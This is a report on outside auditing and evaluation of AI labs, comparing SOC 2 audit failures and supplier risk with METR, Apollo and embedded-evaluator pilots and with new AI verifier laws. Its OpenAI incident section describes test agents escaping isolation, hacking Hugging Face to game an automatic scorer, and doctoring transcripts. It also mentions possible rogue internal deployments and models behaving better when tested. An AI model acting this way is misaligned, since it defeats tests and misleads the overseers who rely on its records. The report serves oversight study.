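The AICPA also changed how it checks auditors. Other accountants review the work of firms in its programme every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it joins. The firm could therefore sign hundreds of reports before anyone checked one, and customers may assume that an enrolled firm has already passed a review.

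Under new guidance, peer reviewers who see warning signs should select several reports, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work fails to meet professional standards (Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). This would quickly expose a firm that copied every report, but if a firm copied only one in ten, a random selection of five would include at least two copies only about 8% of the time.

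Companies that relied on the reports may suffer the most. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that they may be legally liable if the certifications prove to be flawed. Scape, a Delve customer, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) on 20 March, assuring readers that its security controls worked independently of Delve. That may well be true, but Scape no longer had the outside evidence for it.

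### A security scanner that spread an attack

Even a checking tool made in good faith can put its users at risk if attackers take it over. Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their product, often on a system that also holds passwords and the keys for publishing software.

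In March 2026, attackers gained control of Trivy's release process and distributed versions that stole passwords and keys. They also attached old version labels to the malicious code, so even developers who had avoided updating could receive it. LiteLLM, a popular tool that lets programs use AI models from many companies, ran Trivy in its build process. Attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials and released two malicious versions of it on 24 March, putting the passwords and keys of people who had never used Trivy at risk.

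Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, said it was among those affected. On 1 April, Lisa Gill filed a class action accusing Mercor of failing to maintain basic security, according to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, which counted five lawsuits in seven days. A court still has to test her allegation. Captain Compliance also points out that a breach at a supplier shared by competing labs can expose all their secrets at once.

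LiteLLM had also been a Delve customer and switched to a rival, Vanta, after the attack (Simplify's *Delve Technologies*). The stolen keys explain Mercor's breach more directly than trust in fraudulent audits, which Captain Compliance blames. A genuine SOC 2 examination might not have prevented the attack, since an auditor would probably have counted a vulnerability scanner in LiteLLM's favour.

Developers can reduce this risk by pinning the code they run to its hash instead of a version label, and by keeping publishing keys on a different system from the scanner. A lab could likewise run a monitoring vendor's software without access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The vendor would then see less, so the benefit of any extra access has to outweigh the damage an attacker could do with it.

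### Errors and leaks at World-Check

World-Check is a database that banks use to screen customers for links to crime, terrorism or political office. Thomson Reuters used to own it, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) does now. In 2014, HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London, citing only its "risk appetite". The mosque later discovered that World-Check had placed it in its terrorism category, even though new managers had taken over from an extremist leadership years earlier. The mosque sued Thomson Reuters, which apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs.

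The settlement is good evidence that the entry was wrong, but HSBC never confirmed that it had relied on the entry. Many other banks used the same database, so the mosque could have faced the same error at another bank. A second database would help only if its staff had researched the mosque themselves instead of copying the old news reports that the first one used.

Copies of World-Check have also leaked. In 2016, the security researcher Chris Vickery found a two-year-old version with about 2.2 million records on an unprotected server. In 2024, hackers claimed to have stolen 5.3 million records, and LSEG said they came from a third party's copy, not its own systems. Anyone who gives sensitive data to many customers relies on even the least careful of them to protect it, and an AI evaluator that shared its secret test questions with several regulators would face the same problem.

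### Why the cases give no failure rate

The known cases may not be typical, because each became public through something unusual, such as a carelessly configured spreadsheet or a mosque's persistence. The Delve files include hundreds of reports, but they cover only one vendor's customers. Pawlicki believes that most SOC 2 reports are sound, but the AICPA benefits from public confidence in them.

Secureframe, another compliance software vendor, went through 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that audit for SOC 2. Those records show how reviewers graded the firms, but not how often the reviewers missed a copied or invented report. To estimate how common such reports are, an investigator could draw reports at random from all the firms and check the evidence behind each. If 100 reports all proved genuine, the investigator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all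 reports were false. An AI regulator could sample its verifiers' reports in the same way, but with only a few dozen evaluations a year, it would learn much less from each sample.

### Financial regulators and shared suppliers

The European Union and the UK have rules for when many financial companies depend on the same supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether they could replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it too heavily.

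They also need an exit plan for each important service. The contract must give the customer and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier, and it must require the supplier to return the customer's data in a usable form and keep the service running while the customer moves. These terms reduce lock-in. In the earlier example of a regulator that stored incident reports with a vendor, an exit plan that halved the cost of moving would also halve the vendor's advantage of $200,000 a year.

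EU authorities can also designate a supplier as critical, based on how many important companies use it, what they use it for and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as LSEG Data and Risk, part of the group that owns World-Check. A lead authority can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial companies suspend or end their use of the supplier.

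In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators supervise designated suppliers, which must map the resources behind their services, test how they would cope with severe disruption and report major incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, so none had yet had to follow them.

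Both regimes concentrate on whether a service keeps running. They would help if a screening database went offline, but much less if it stayed online with false entries. They would also have been little help with Delve, whose customers received their reports on time. An AI regulator could copy the register to see how many labs use the same evaluator or monitoring tool, and it could demand the same exit rights. It would still need another evaluator to switch to, and money to keep that evaluator in practice before an emergency.

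## Outside evaluators at AI labs, 2025 to 2026

METR, a US nonprofit, is the best documented outside evaluator of advanced AI models. It measures what models can do on their own and looks for signs that they might act against their developers. METR often publishes the terms on which a lab gave it access, so its reports show how much control the lab kept.

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model through an interface. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this, but readers could not tell whether the approval had changed anything.

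METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. The labs almost certainly did not welcome that conclusion, but METR published it even though they controlled its access.

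### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

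Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, studied the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to explain how it had put the data together, and for two more in mid-August to fill gaps they had pointed out. The extra visits allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. Until the last visit, they thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project, but it was an agent's name.

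OpenAI chose the period to study, 26 June to 13 July. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The report therefore covers what the agents did in those weeks, but not whether OpenAI should have anticipated the attack or whether it responded well.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even at an hour per transcript, three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read only 180 of them. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Because OpenAI provided the credits and unusually high usage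 limits, its own models probably did most of this reading. A model that judges similar models may share their blind spots.

The transcripts were not completely reliable either. In about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, an agent had made small alterations so that it appeared to have run a different command. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, adds that the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A second team that regrades saved transcripts would still need records that the model under test could not edit.

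OpenAI had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

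### How far to trust the findings

The critics' best evidence is a footnote in the report, where METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate later incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI had no fee to withhold, but it could refuse METR access in the future.

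The findings embarrassed OpenAI, but METR writes that the company answered questions openly, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data on request. METR considers the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

As with Fox-IT's report on DigiNotar, any pressure from the company would have softened the findings, so METR's report is good evidence that OpenAI's agents behaved at least as badly as it describes. It is weaker evidence about anything it leaves out. METR worked from records OpenAI had assembled, whereas PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to examine, and METR warns that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. METR also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and could not confirm its contents.

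### Attacks on the evaluator

METR (2026) has also described two security incidents of its own from the first half of the year, which it considers near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app built largely by prompting an AI. A fault in the app silently switched off its login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal the key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR suspects the attacker found the server by searching newly registered websites, possibly in the same certificate logs that help expose false certificates.

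METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many error messages. The credits were also free, so METR did not receive the bills that could have alerted a paying customer, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the account.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to advanced models. Around the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data. Some of this data came from sensitive models, and METR had put it in the viewer's database by accident. METR disconnected the database during the attack but reconnected it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher then found and reported the fault. METR believes that the hackers never discovered it and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

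METR already had a SOC 2 Type I report. Such a report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, so it could not guarantee that a researcher would never put a key on a personal server. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services to a separate system and added spending alerts where it could. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes, but it still admitted mistakes that outsiders might never have discovered.

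Badly run evaluations can also put other people at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic planned to ask METR for an independent review.

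### From the finished model to the training run

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the labs. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can also do harm inside a company long before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

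In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some staff-like access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access and resources or their findings barely influenced the companies' decisions.

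Some practical questions were still open. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Under its proposal, evaluators would start with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay can protect users while a weakness remains unfixed, but a long one would leave customers and regulators relying on a model with a known fault.

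### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

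| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | It cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and correct training | Researchers inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
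| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

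Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms do not require anyone to send it to a regulator.

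Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions, and it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said.

The restriction on what employees say may matter most for problems that nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She says only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to staff, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before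 any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee with a complaint about management may well stay silent.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the pilots gave them deep access to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

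Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators and gave them useful work. But he concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's promise. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that promise, since the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention it. He also thinks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

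By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access too narrow to test the claims in Apollo's assessment. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, even before the dispute, Apollo considered the terms too weak for the pilot to count as a credible embedded evaluation.

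The talks are unfinished, so outsiders don't yet know how much access Apollo will get. But Apollo's right to discuss its working conditions has already been useful, because outsiders heard about the dispute less than three weeks after the pilot began. Publicity also seems to be Apollo's main leverage, and Chen's response suggests that using it could damage the relationship. A government inspector with a legal right to see the records could complain without risking that access.

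### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a way to compare these arrangements. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor can see and how confident its conclusions can be:

- **AAL-1** is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited time. The auditor relies heavily on the developer's statements.
- **AAL-2** also looks at the company's practices, using interviews, decision records and a sample of internal tests.
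- **AAL-3** would give the auditor enough access to detect deliberate deception by the developer.
- **AAL-4** would verify the developer's claims continuously, with the strongest protection against deception.

A January 2026 paper found that even the best outside assessments lacked the independent access to non-public information that is standard in established industries. According to a summary by the security firm RockCyber, the paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and wants the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

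Since then, METR has read raw transcripts at OpenAI, and the new pilots cover training records and internal tests. Evaluators now see much more non-public information, but the lab still decides what they see. METR's six-day investigation was as short and narrow as an AAL-1 audit, though some of its evidence was more detailed than an interface could provide. Apollo's planned interviews and use of internal records would bring its evaluation closer to AAL-2, but only for one kind of risk. Neither arrangement could rule out that OpenAI had withheld an important file.

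### AEF-1, clause by clause

More access also gives evaluators more to lose if a lab shuts them out. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report. The main clauses on independence are:

- **Section 2.2:** The lab under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
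- **Section 2.4:** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.
- **Section 2.4(3):** Its disclosures must include a competitor's shares in the evaluator.
- **Section 2.4(5):** The evaluator must state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these clauses leave serious gaps. Section 2.2 does not stop a lab from controlling an evaluator that assesses its rivals. For example, OpenAI could control the organisation that evaluates Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose OpenAI's shares in it. By contrast, heart specialists who write treatment guidelines cannot vote on recommendations that affect a competitor of a company they have ties to.

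Section 2.4(5) covers current jobs but not recent ones, past consulting or job offers. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, although the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was correctly "No". He also names an economist who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its report on several labs, including OpenAI. The report's checklist did not include the economist's previous job.

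Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures for the job talks, so readers could learn about them despite the checklist. But a less open evaluator could give the same answer and disclose nothing more. A question about the past four years would be easy to add to the checklist, and it would not shrink the small pool of experts, because people who disclose an old job can still work on an evaluation.

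Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard neglects ties through family, friends and colleagues. The standard mentions shares held by a spouse, but its checklist would not cover shares an evaluator had given to his sister.

Rules on staff and shares also cannot address an evaluator's hope of future access, which METR admits affected its judgment. Disclosing that hope at least lets readers know about the pressure, but removing it would take someone other than the lab to guarantee access, such as a regulator that could require the lab to admit the same evaluator again.

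OpenAI's protocols for the new pilots cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company. These protocols and the Forum's separate rules on ownership and pay for embedded evaluators address some of Bak-Coleman's objections about money and jobs, but not his objection about access.

### Donors and shared beliefs

Evaluators that refuse labs' money need other funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces much of it to wealthy donors who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has spent heavily on AI safety. People also move between the labs, the charities and the evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member,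 advised OpenAI and worked at a charity linked to effective altruism.

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust" in its work. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same connections between oil companies and environmental inspectors. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual good intentions do not change the structure, and that the public also has to believe evaluators are independent.

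The network shows that donors could influence evaluators, but not that any donor changed a report. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. A donor with shares in a lab might prefer a reassuring result, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might find an alarming result more convincing. Bak-Coleman also has a view on the risk of catastrophe, and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims".

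Shared beliefs can affect even evaluators who have no financial interest. Beliefs may influence who takes on the work, as with the forensic psychologists in Neal's survey. People who already worry about AI escaping human control may be more likely to become AI evaluators, and they may do excellent work on that danger but overlook others. All of OpenAI's first pilots concern alignment and safeguards, although OpenAI had a say in this and Transluce also studies risks such as harm to children. Rules on financial interests would not fix this problem, but a regulator could fund evaluators from different fields to examine the same model.

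### When a lab owns or funds the test

An evaluator can also be a company that sells shares to investors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and nineteen months later OpenAI chose Goodfire to examine its models. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still owns the shares or has any control. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may therefore have ties to two competing labs. An offer to buy an evaluator can create a conflict of interest even if no sale follows, because the owners may hope for another offer.

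In 2026, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a tool that software companies use to test AI applications for weaknesses. Promptfoo works with models from many developers, so some customers now use a tool owned by OpenAI to check products from OpenAI and its rivals. Its core program is open source, so outsiders can inspect its tests or maintain their own copy. But most customers probably will not do either, and OpenAI decides which new tests to develop first.

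Meta's stake in Scale AI shows how quickly such a tie can affect a vendor's business. Scale supplied training data to competing labs and published rankings of their models, and in early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as an approved outside evaluator. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive left to work for Meta. OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same. Large labs could leave, but a government agency that had built its testing around Scale would have found it harder.

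Funding a test can also give a lab privileged access to it. The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it.

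Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch also held back some solutions for independent testing, and it admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The first result may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the problem set. But customers could not have bought the performance OpenAI had announced, and they learned this only because Epoch repeated the test.

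## What AI laws and agreements require of verifiers

Outside assessors work at OpenAI only by invitation, but legislators have begun to make outside assessment a legal duty. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would require some of them to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Under most of these rules, the developer still chooses its verifier.

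### Seven questions about each text

Illinois's SB 315 covers developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification, and Virginia has chosen to study it.

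The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) nationally. The White House accord is a two-page agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on notified bodies, organisations that member states designate to check products before sale.

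| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (rules for IVOs) | White House accord | EU AI Act (notified bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, except for police, migration and EU institutions' systems |
| Who pays? | Developer | Party assessed, at market rates | Not stated, presumably the developer | Not stated, presumably the developer | Developer |
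| Which ties are barred? | Financial interests in either direction; pay that depends on results | Ties that impair independence; auditing one's own work; pay that depends on results | Regulations would decide; IVOs must be independent of the AI industry | None | Ties to the developer or its competitors; consultancy |
| Who sees the report first? | Developer | Developer | Government and developer together | Developer | Developer |
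| Who may order a repeat? | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Nobody | National authorities can examine the system themselves |
| Who can remove the verifier? | Only the developer, by hiring another | State agency | Under Secretary | Only the developer | National authority that designated it |
| Who is liable? | Developer, for fines of up to $3 million | Ordinary law applies | Developer, for fines; IVO only for willful misconduct | Nobody, under the accord | National law decides; the body must usually carry insurance |

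### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own promises

Under SB 315, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

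NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. For the pathogen claim, an auditor would check that the developer had run the biology tests it promised. A developer that had run them would pass even if they were too easy. The law may even reward vague commitments. The center quotes one developer's commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find it had violated.

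OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, but technology trade groups called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. The center answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage firms to build the missing expertise. Demand will probably bring more firms into the market, but it will not show which of them are competent. The law requires auditors to have technical expertise in model safety but creates no body to license them, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is qualified.

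New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of lobbying.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

SB 813 became law without its original liability shield, though some commentary describes it as a failed bill or as a liability shield. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. Developers can still show a jury a favourable report, so they have some reason to prefer a lenient verifier, though less than under the early version.

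The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026)). The state agency has until the start of 2028 to write its criteria and its procedures for suspending IVOs. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and "lapses in cybersecurity". Such lapses would include a mistake like METR's exposed server, and few other AI rules for verifiers mention them.

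AB 1405 is stricter. From 2029, anyone selling an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from judging systems they helped to build. Individuals may not discuss a job with a company while auditing it. This rule would have prohibited the job talks that Bak-Coleman found during a METR assessment, if the law had covered that work. Individuals also may not audit work they were responsible for as employees of the company in the previous 12 months.

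An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor can submit a lenient report and start negotiating a job with the company days later.

The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state. The agency therefore depends on complaints to find bad auditors. The law lets anyone report misconduct online, protects auditors' employees who do so, and requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

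The law sets easier terms for licensed accountants. It treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those standards are detailed and long established, but some accountants allegedly ignored them in the Delve case.

California still does not require audits of AI developers, so its register may have little to regulate at first. Illinois requires audits but has no register.

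### The accord's December deadline

The White House accord calls for four layers of control: the company's safety controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

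It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has set those standards.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a larger gap in the accord's failure to define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

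Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so those rules would probably bring it business and keep out some cheaper rivals. Her description of the gap is still easy to check because the accord is short and contains no such definitions. She also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically have the skills to assess every part of an AI system, which counts against AB 1405's presumption that accountants who follow their own standards are competent.

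The task force behind the accord may fill the gap by letting the industry write the rules. Its chair, Jay Clayton, could permit companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). US accounting firms relied on a similar arrangement until the Enron scandal.

The accord's advantage is that its signatories, including some companies that might otherwise have waited, have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois can require them to.

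### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill has two levels. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit much like Illinois's. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an IVO to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. An assessment would go through these steps:

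1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it needs.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any limits on what the IVO could examine.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough.
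4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the government its response, along with the IVO's opinion of it.

The second step would prevent a developer from asking for a softer draft before the government saw the findings, a power that OpenAI had over METR's reports. The developer could still negotiate with the IVO before the report was finished, and it would decide first what to hide from the public. Federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, but the public could not use freedom of information law to get the full report.

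Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators more freedom. Under its plan, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, evaluators would publish their own reviews. They would have to protect confidential information but could criticise the developer's risk report and the developer's conduct during the review.

The IVO also has a much harder task under the FRONTIER Act than an Illinois auditor has. It must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Engineers can estimate some of these quantities, but deciding how many medical discoveries would justify a given risk of a pandemic is a political judgement of the kind Hadfield and Clark would leave to governments.

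### Repeats and revoked licences

Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is the closest thing to a back-check in any of the US texts, but the bill does not require a minimum number of repeats, random selection or a different IVO, so a verifier could check its own work.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence from the industry. The Under Secretary would also have to do so if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out.

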